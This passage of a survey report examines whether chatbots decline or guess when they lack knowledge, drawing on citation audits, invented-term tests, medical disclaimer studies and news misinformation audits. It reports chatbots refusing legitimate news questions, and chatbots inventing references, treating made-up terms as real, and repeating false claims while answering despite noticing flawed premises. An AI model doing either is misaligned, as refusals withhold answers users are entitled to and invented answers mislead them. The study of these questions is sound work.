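*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) counts errors in individual fields of a reference, such as journal and volume. Of the three models it compares, GPT-5 invented the most fields (2.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the most blank (13.8%). A model can leave a field blank to show that a detail is missing and still provide the rest of the reference.

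Users of the chatbot app may see fewer invented references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the ChatGPT-5 app invented 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, while an earlier study found a rate of 7.9% for GPT-4o mini. The two studies used different prompts and browsing conditions, so the small drop is weak evidence of progress.

### Declining a question but filling a list

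Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest rate of failed references in Naser's audit, yet its guess rate of 26% was the lowest in AA-Omniscience in November 2025. One difference is that the AA-Omniscience prompt invited models to admit ignorance, and "I don't know" is a complete reply to a factual question. Naser's prompt asked for eight papers, and that reply would have provided none.

*Beware ChatGPT Makes Up References*, a June 2023 article in the urology newspaper AUANews, describes the same contrast. ChatGPT apologised that it had no direct access to scholarly articles when simply asked for some, but it listed four when asked for older articles on a particular kidney condition. Two were fake, and the other two contained odd errors.

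Lists of references may be especially risky because a chatbot writes by continuing a text. The best-known papers on a topic are likely to come first. Once the model has run out of those, the text already contains several complete references, and another in the same format is a more likely continuation than an admission that there are no more. A longer list also creates more chances for a fake reference. If a model invented each reference independently 10% of the time, a list of eight would contain at least one fake 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

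Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4.5 Haiku also invented a third of the references when Topaz and colleagues asked for one at a time. Any request that leaves a space for an answer may encourage a model to fill it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, gave models 2,600 mathematics questions that had no answer and told them to put their final answer in a box. GPT-4o responded appropriately to 41% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 42%. An automatic classifier found that in 60% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 70% of Claude's, the model mentioned the problem with the question but answered anyway.

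### Things that do not exist

The wording of a question can also imply that the thing it asks about exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Six open-weight models treated the invented terms and names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller set of invented terms, with rates of 2.8% and 35.0%.

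The study included two pairs of successive versions. Across four kinds of question about invented terms and names, Google's Gemma 2 9B failed to decline an average of about 15% of the time, and the slightly larger Gemma 3 12B about 71%. Larger Gemma models changed in the same direction in Li's test of obscure facts, so the regression was probably not limited to made-up words. Alibaba's models hardly changed, going from 8% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 9% for Qwen 3 8B. The models that declined most often on invented things also tended to decline more on real ones.

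Models sometimes decline to describe an invented thing but still give false or invented information about something related. Jung and Gonen found this in 11 of the 64 such refusals they read.

A newer version can also invent answers more often than its predecessor when it is given documents to work from. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that, when asked about facts missing from a set of documents, GLM-4.5 invented an answer 2.1% of the time and its successor, GLM-4.6, did so 9.7% of the time. The models had access to the documents and only had to detect that the answer was missing.

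Monperrus's biography test covers more commercial versions but has only one reply from each. GPT-3.5 Turbo made five errors, GPT-4 seven, GPT-4o two, GPT-5 none, GPT-5.1 two and GPT-5.2 none. Gemini 2.5 Pro made one and Gemini 3 Pro four, while Grok 3 made four and Grok 4 nine. Some of these were ordinary mistakes, and longer replies had more room for errors. Qwen3 235B came closest to returning nothing, replying that there was no widely recognised person of that name.

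BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests chatbots with questions that have nonsensical premises. Three AI models grade whether each reply clearly challenges the nonsense, partly challenges it or accepts it, and they agree about 80% of the time, according to Arena. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus models began to challenge it more than 70% of the time late that year.

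OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was below that level in May 2026. Its chat version clearly challenged 34 of 100 nonsense questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27, according to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's page for the test. On an older set of 55 questions, it clearly challenged only 8 and accepted 27. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, argues that the scoring rewards blunt refusal as well as the ability to spot nonsense. A model that notices the flaw but still tries to help could therefore lose points, which may explain some of GPT-5.5's partial challenges.

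## Medical disclaimers and refusals on news questions

Some of a chatbot's caution depends on a question's subject rather than on what the model knows. A chatbot may add that it isn't a doctor when asked about a mole, or decline to discuss politics when asked about an election. Both habits faded between 2022 and 2025, but this made chatbots less willing to admit ignorance only if the old warnings and refusals reflected what they knew.

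### Disclaimers in medical answers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several companies on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images. The questions came from common online searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Every model received each question or image three times.

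A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated the model's limits, for example that it was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. By this measure, the average disclaimer rate for medical questions fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% for 2023 to 1.05% for 2025.

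The years are the models' release dates, but the researchers queried all the models through APIs between February and April 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022, and its 26.3% figure comes from the version OpenAI was offering in 2025, which may have behaved differently from the one ChatGPT's first users saw. The researchers also fitted a trend line that falls by 8.1 percentage points a year, but it is based on only four yearly averages.

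A single model can distort those averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers to medical questions, more than twice the 2022 rate. If the 2024 average is a simple mean of that year's nine models, like the averages for the other years, the other eight averaged little more than 1%, and disclaimers had almost disappeared from their text answers a year earlier than the yearly averages suggest.

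Following each company separately avoids this problem. The table shows the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer.

| Company | Older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
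| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% |

The rate fell at all four companies, so the decline doesn't come from a changing mix of companies. The results for images are less uniform.

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
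| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The four 2025 models in this table included disclaimers on images at an average rate of about 10%, not the reported 1.05%. That means the rate fell by about half after 2023, not to almost zero. Disclaimers did almost disappear from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models. GPT-4o's rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. Google's models kept many of their disclaimers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash used them more often on chest X-rays than Gemini 1.5 Flash had.

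Whether a disclaimer appeared depended heavily on the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The model's uncertainty probably did not differ this much between the two subjects, and a mistake about drugs can be just as dangerous as one about mental health.

Models included disclaimers more often with high-risk images, such as malignant skin conditions, than with low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of the most suspicious group. A patient could have learned something from this pattern about how serious a finding might be, but not about how sure the model was.

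Sharma and colleagues also found that models which diagnosed images more accurately used fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). The correlation was strongest for mammograms (−0.70) and was not statistically significant for chest X-rays (−0.48) or skin images (−0.47). Release date alone could produce this correlation, because newer models tend to be more accurate and to use fewer disclaimers. The correlation also compares whole models with one another, whereas showing that disclaimers reflected a model's knowledge would require evidence that each model dropped them mainly on the images it read correctly.

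### Advice to see a doctor

A chatbot that no longer mentions its own limits may still tell people to get medical help. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested for both disclaimers and referrals. In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered, through an API, the same 227 real messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms they had not yet seen a doctor about.

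GPT-4o then rated every reply on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer or referral, through a general disclaimer, to urgent advice to see a professional. Its ratings agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors. Of the replies, 97% included advice to see a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

Grok 3's results show how much the definition of a disclaimer matters. It gave no disclaimers on Sharma and colleagues' medical questions, but 89% of its replies to Reis's patients contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions also differed, and a person with unexplained symptoms needs a referral more than someone looking up a drug interaction. Reis cites an earlier study that used a narrow definition and found disclaimers in only 10.8% to 13.1% of ChatGPT's answers about hepatitis B.

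The referrals were also more informative than a fixed warning would have been. Two raters had judged 34% of the messages to be low urgency, but those messages received only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals, or 7%. The study can't show whether referrals have become more or less common, because it tested each model once. It also recorded only the strongest advice in each reply, so it didn't record an "I am not a doctor" that appeared next to a referral.

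At least one test found referrals less common. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared chatbots' orthodontic advice and found that insufficient referral was a safety concern in 16 of Copilot's 40 replies, 15 of Gemini's, 5 of Claude's and 2 of ChatGPT's.

Newer tests of disclaimers give conflicting results. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about low back pain. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included a health disclaimer in every answer to the 25 text questions, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude included none for the five questions with images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, a far higher rate than on Sharma and colleagues'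 images.

Prompt wording may explain some of this disagreement. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* counted disclaimers and referrals together in answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. GPT-4o included them in 1.3% of its answers under one prompt and around 70% under another. The newer tests therefore show that the near-zero rates from 2025 don't apply to every kind of medical question, but they don't establish that disclaimers have returned.

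Disclaimers would help readers judge a chatbot's answers if they appeared mainly on the risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented patients. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that were potentially harmful.

Chatbots that drop "I am not a doctor" are therefore mostly dropping a general warning, not an admission of ignorance. The warning may still have protected people. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers barely changed how readers saw AI-generated text, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

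### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

Refusals on news questions have been tracked through a longer series of tests. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began auditing the leading chatbots in July 2024. For each audit, it picks ten false claims spreading online about politics, health, international affairs or companies, and turns each into three prompts. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the neutral prompt asks about the claim, the leading prompt assumes it is true, and the malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

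NewsGuard gives ten chatbots thirty prompts each and sorts the 300 replies into those that repeat a false claim, those that debunk it, and "non-responses", which do neither. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while replies repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a trade-off, in which chatbots answered more often and spread more falsehoods as a result.

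The audits in between complicate that account. The table covers NewsGuard's *July 2024 -- Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and the company's audits for August through December 2024 and for March, April, June, July and August 2025. The last column gives the guess rate, counting a repeated claim as a wrong answer and a non-response as declining.

| Audit | Non-response | Repeated the claim | Debunked it | Guess rate |
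|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 51% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 37% |
| September 2024 | 20% | 18% | 62% | 47% |
| October 2024 | 22% | 25% | 54% | 53% |
| November 2024 | 18% | 27% | 56% | 60% |
| December 2024 | 22% | 40% | 38% | 65% |
| March 2025 | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| April 2025 | 13% | 28% | 58% | 68% |
| June 2025 | 12% | 28% | 60% | 71% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 80% |
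| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 100% |

August 2024 was an unusual starting point because it had the most non-responses of these eleven audits and, tied with September, the fewest repeated claims. Between July 2024 and July 2025, falsehoods fell instead of rising, from 30% to 20%, even though non-responses also fell, from 29% to 5%. Even between the two Augusts, debunks rose by 14 points, so correct answers in effect replaced nearly half of the lost non-responses.

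Non-responses fell much more steadily than false claims rose. In the summer of 2024, when the chatbots failed to debunk a false claim, they repeated it about half the time or less, but a year later they nearly always did.

The share of replies that repeat false claims varies from month to month partly because NewsGuard tests new claims each time, and each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies. *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's report for June 2025 (Talbot and Olson, 2025), describes a rumour, repeated by well-known newspapers, that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel. Six days after the rumour first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed such deliveries, and six repeated the rumour as fact. NewsGuard suggests that July's results were better because there were fewer breaking stories, which gave fact-checkers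 time to publish corrections that the chatbots could find.

Results for individual chatbots also weaken the idea of a simple trade-off. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. It had already answered every prompt in 2024, so a new willingness to answer can't explain its decline. Claude repeated 10% of the claims in both audits, although it too answered every prompt in 2025. Each chatbot gave only 30 replies per audit, which makes small changes unreliable, but Perplexity's decline is too large to attribute to the small sample.

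A chatbot that declines a malicious prompt, such as a request for an article that presents a hoax as true, is refusing to help spread a falsehood, whatever it knows about the claim. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported during the 2024 US election campaign that around 70% of the falsehoods chatbots repeated came in reply to such prompts. Many of the falsehoods that NewsGuard counted were therefore texts that chatbots wrote on request, not mistakes in answering sincere questions.

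NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, just as it does when a chatbot repeats a false claim. But in an earlier audit of Russian propaganda, it put chatbots that avoided answering under "No Misinformation", together with those that debunked the claim, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, close to the spring 2025 rates. The company announced another audit of the same 11 chatbots in May 2026. Neither announcement gives a non-response rate, so they don't show whether the chatbots still answer every question.

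NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a joint test with NewsGuard in July 2026 that left out the malicious prompts. Six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked about three-quarters of the stories on average. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six pointed out the false premise. Correcting the premise is better than refusing to answer, because the reader learns what is wrong with the question.

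Some of the weaker replies expressed doubt, but only late in the text. Meta AI presented a fake magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as genuine, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such replies as debunks. An audit that sorts replies only into answers and non-responses would not record this kind of partial admission.

### Ordinary news questions from the BBC and EBU

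NewsGuard tests chatbots only on falsehoods, while two rounds of research by European broadcasters used ordinary questions. The BBC ran the first round in December 2024 and the second in May and June 2025 with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the second round, 22 organisations in 18 countries took part. Journalists rated the replies of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions that audiences had asked, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?"

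BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the chatbots refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%) in the second round, down from 3% in the first. The first-round figure comes from the BBC alone, but the BBC's own count also fell, from 13 refusals to one. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13. The other chatbots together refused one BBC question in each round, so almost the entire drop reflects a change in Gemini.

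Errors in the answers the BBC assessed became less common over the same period, even as chatbots refused fewer questions. The share of answers with at least one significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini, which had stopped refusing, improved the most in accuracy, with significant problems falling from 46% to 25% of its answers.

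Other changes between the rounds could have contributed to the improvement. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round but free versions of all four chatbots in the second. The organisers of the second round also had to choose questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are hard for chatbots.

The two sets of results are compatible. A search usually finds the right answer to an ordinary question, such as how many countries will host a World Cup, so refusing only withholds it. But when a rumour is new, a search may find mostly copies of it, and declining to answer can be the better choice.

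The journalists also wanted more from a cautious chatbot than refusals. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini, like the other chatbots, had offered explanation instead of "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". The BBC/EBU toolkit for developers, published with the report, lists both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident as faults.

### How web search changed refusals

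A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cut-off. Early versions of ChatGPT could not look anything up, so the honest reply to a question about a later event was that the model's knowledge ended before it. This reply is a crude form of epistemic abstention, because a model can give it by comparing dates without checking whether it knows the particular fact.

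With web search, the chatbot queries a search engine and writes its answer from the pages or extracts it receives, so the event's date is no longer a reason to decline. A chatbot that stops giving its cut-off message because it can now look up the answer has not become less willing to admit ignorance.

However, search doesn't always supply that answer. In late May 2025, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told one of the broadcasters in the BBC/EBU study that he was still pope. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same reply. A cut-off message would at least have warned readers that the information might be old.

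When chatbots refuse political questions, the reason is usually company policy, so adding search doesn't stop the refusals. A chatbot may be able to look up a candidate's voting record and still decline to discuss it. Only the company can lift such a restriction, and lifting it doesn't make the chatbot less willing to admit ignorance. Companies can also tighten restrictions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

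Chatbots' refusals to discuss sensitive topics and their refusals for lack of knowledge seem to have declined at about the same time. Axios reports that in 2024 most chatbots had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics, and not to respond when they didn't "know" the answer. NewsGuard mentions both refusals to discuss sensitive topics and messages about knowledge cut-offs when it explains the fall in refusals from 31% to zero. Its totals combine these with refusals of malicious requests, so they don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

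Some evidence suggests that search was not the only cause. By March 2025, several chatbots in NewsGuard's audit could search the web, but the group as a whole still gave non-responses to 11% of prompts. In the Tow Center's test that winter, every AI search tool except ChatGPT left at least one query unanswered, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Chatbots with search can still decline to answer, so how often they do also depends on how their makers set them up.

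A better test would vary the subject of the question and the date of the event separately. A refusal to explain the result of a 2015 election can't be due to a knowledge cut-off, while a refusal to give last night's football score is unlikely to be due to a political restriction. Researchers could ask both kinds of question with search on and off and repeat them with each new version, which none of these audits did.

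Chatbots with search now need to admit a different kind of ignorance, that they searched and did not find the answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news. The best answered about 95% correctly. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% arose because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and another 33% because it used a source that covered the same topic but gave different facts.

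One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. A BBC Hindi article had put it at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and it answered 10%. The researchers write that chatbots gave little or no sign when they switched sources like this. The multiple-choice format probably encouraged them to pick an answer, but people who ask about the news also expect one.

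The researchers then changed one detail in some questions to make the premise false. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the error 80% of the time but gave a correct final answer only 55% of the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 46%. So both chatbots often pointed out the error and still gave a wrong final answer.

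## Explanation by capability: do newer models decline less because they know more?

The simplest explanation for falling abstention is that newer models can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to decline. Abstention would therefore fall from one generation to the next even if companies never changed how their models respond to questions they can't answer.

The leading models do answer more factual questions correctly. Between November 2025 and autumn 2026, the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test rose from 39% to 67%. But not every new release is more accurate than the model it replaces. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 scored barely higher than o3.

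More training can fill some of the gaps in a model's knowledge, but not all of them. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Even a very knowledgeable model will therefore be asked questions that it ought to decline.

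### What the argument predicts

Two quantities determine how often a model declines: how many questions it fails to get right, and how often it guesses on those.

share declined = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − guess rate)

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30. It guesses on half of the 60 questions it doesn't get right, so its guess rate is 50%. If its successor gets 70 right and has the same guess rate, it will get 15 wrong and decline 15. Extra knowledge alone should therefore reduce wrong answers and abstentions in the same proportion and leave the guess rate unchanged. If the successor instead gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its guess rate has risen to about 67%, and extra knowledge explains 15 of the 20 lost abstentions.

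Knowledge might also affect the guess rate. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. A small rise in the guess rate could therefore be a side effect of partial knowledge.

The record on invented references fits the prediction well. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, OpenAI's newer models invented far fewer papers, while their guess rate stayed at about 99%.

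### Two small models with nearly equal knowledge

The argument fails for two OpenAI models that know about the same amount. o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 24% and 22% of the SimpleQA questions right, but o4-mini declined 1% of them and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Their guess rates were 99% (75 / 76) and 33% (26 / 78).

If the newer model had guessed at the same rate as the older one, it would have answered 77% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%. Knowledge therefore explains none of the rise in declined questions from 1% to 52%.

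Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model that guesses is sometimes right by chance and a cautious one may decline questions it could have answered. The newer model may therefore know more than its 22% accuracy indicates. If so, the capability argument is even weaker, because it predicts that a model with more knowledge will decline less.

The table below shows the same calculation for other pairs. The middle column gives how often the newer model would have declined if only its accuracy had changed. The SimpleQA rows use results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The last row uses the AA-Omniscience rates given earlier and counts partly correct answers as declined.

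| Older and newer model | Older model declined | Expected from the change in accuracy | Newer model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1% | 1% | 52% |
| o3, GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 (fast version) | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 6% |

In the three SimpleQA pairs, accuracy barely changed and the newer model declined to answer more often. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the change in accuracy accounts for roughly 60% of the drop in declined questions, and a higher guess rate accounts for the rest.

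The comparison between the two small models rules out knowledge as the reason one declines more often, but it doesn't show which of their other differences mattered. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models with the goal of reducing hallucinations, including when they answer from memory. It also gave the full-size reasoning model impossible tasks, such as ones that required a disabled tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The small models may also differ in size and training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. The goal of reducing hallucinations can't be the whole explanation, since the full-size GPT-5 still declined only 5% of the questions.

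OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini said it was expected that o4-mini would do worse than o1 and o3 on questions about people, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The company repeated this explanation in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models. SimpleQA accuracy was 6.7% for gpt-oss-20b, 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini, and the share of wrong answers fell as accuracy rose, from 91.4% to 78.2% and 75.0%. But the guess rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer, hardly changed. It was 98%, 94% and 98%, even though accuracy more than tripled from gpt-oss-20b to o4-mini.

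Size helps more when a model can work out by reasoning that a request is impossible than when it has to know whether an unfamiliar name belongs to something real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that no program could fulfil, or that relied on software packages with plausible but made-up names. The share of theoretically impossible requests on which models hallucinated fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. But even the largest models went along with 85% of requests that used made-up packages for two popular programming languages. The two gpt-oss models, which differ in size but share a training recipe, had the same overall hallucination rate, 46%.

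Jung and Gonen found a similar limit in their test with invented terms. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models generally became better at declining as they grew to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), but the 32-billion version made up answers far more often. Specialising a model in a field had no consistent effect either. A medical version of Google's small Gemma 3 model made up answers 47% of the time, against 90% for the general version, while specialised versions of a Mistral model did worse than the original.

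### Do abler models judge their own knowledge better?

A stronger version of the capability argument is that more capable models also recognise more of the gaps in their knowledge, so they should guess less often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did. The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models that ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters but otherwise had the same design.

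The researchers had each model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models were better at this, and seeing several of their own attempts at the question helped them further. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The predictions worked well on trivia, and the predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, such as arithmetic after training on trivia, the predictions still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the percentages were unreliable.

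These results don't carry over easily to chatbots. Most of the models had not gone through preference tuning, and they did best when the prompt contained worked examples. Replacing one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, so a model that is good at weighing the given answers can still be poor at rejecting all of them.

A model might also predict its own success just by judging how hard a question would be for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability but different training text, and each predicted its own results only somewhat better than the other's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran, 2026) tested whether leading models that differ in confidence on a question also differ in performance. Across 20 models and six sets of questions, the link between confidence and performance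 collapsed once Moran removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Their confidence seems to track shared estimates of difficulty, which are a poor guide to what a particular model doesn't know.

Comparisons between older and newer models give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, except among Claude models, where overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose.

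*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models through their choices instead of asking how confident they were. Each model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, so a model with a sense of its own gaps should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Newer models did this better, which supports the stronger argument, but the effect was weak. After Ackerman allowed for obvious signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and topic, the highest correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was more accurate than its better member would have been alone.

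### Having a signal of uncertainty and acting on it

To decline sensibly, a model needs both an internal signal that is lower when it is likely to be wrong and a threshold below which it stops answering. Two models with the same knowledge and signals will decline at different rates if their thresholds differ.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured models' confidence separately from their decisions to decline. The study turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. It then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than the questions' difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence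 was about 77%.

To show that the signal caused the behaviour, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they turned confidence down and 7.0% when they turned it up.

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in this experiment, though it had declined only 1% to 4% on the ordinary SimpleQA tests. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model can therefore decline much more often without any change in what it knows, although the multiple-choice format may also have contributed to the increase here.

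The extra caution did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer, and 30.0% right when it could abstain. If the option to abstain did not much change the answers it still gave, it would have got about three in five of the declined questions right. When a model has only a weak signal of whether its answer is right, a higher threshold for answering removes many right answers along with the wrong ones.

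Thresholds for withholding an answer vary widely between models. In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had four models answer similar questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Their accuracy ranged only from 54% to 65%, but they withheld between 9% and 72% of their answers. A model's stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether it would show an answer than of whether the answer was right.

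A model can also report doubt and answer anyway. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong one, up to 100. At a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models still answered almost every question.

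GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions matched its confidence only 26% of the time. The same model declined more than half of SimpleQA's questions, so its caution there did not extend to every kind of question. Gemini 3 Flash stated its confidence more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its decisions matched that confidence less often, 40% of the time compared with 62%.

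Stated confidence was also a poor guide to when to decline. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if it had followed its stated confidence. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, still below the zero it would have earned by declining every question.

Barkan and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their confidence. They offered models a series of programming jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so accepting made sense whenever a model was more than 50% confident. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched confidence when penalties were small. The mismatch appeared when a model needed to be very sure, and overconfident models easily clear a low threshold.

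Ackerman's results also suggest that training affects the threshold. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering a question themselves when passing it to a teammate would have been better, and GPT-5's chat version did so most strongly. Some models were reluctant to pass questions on even when the teammate had a perfect record.

### Which changes knowledge can explain

Greater knowledge is a good explanation when wrong answers fall but the guess rate stays the same, as with the references invented by OpenAI's models. It also explains part of the fall in calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam and more than half of the drop in declined questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Web search has a similar effect when it lets a chatbot answer a question that an older one would have had to decline.

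Greater knowledge explains only part of the drop in avoidance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. If only knowledge had changed, avoidance and wrong answers would both have fallen.

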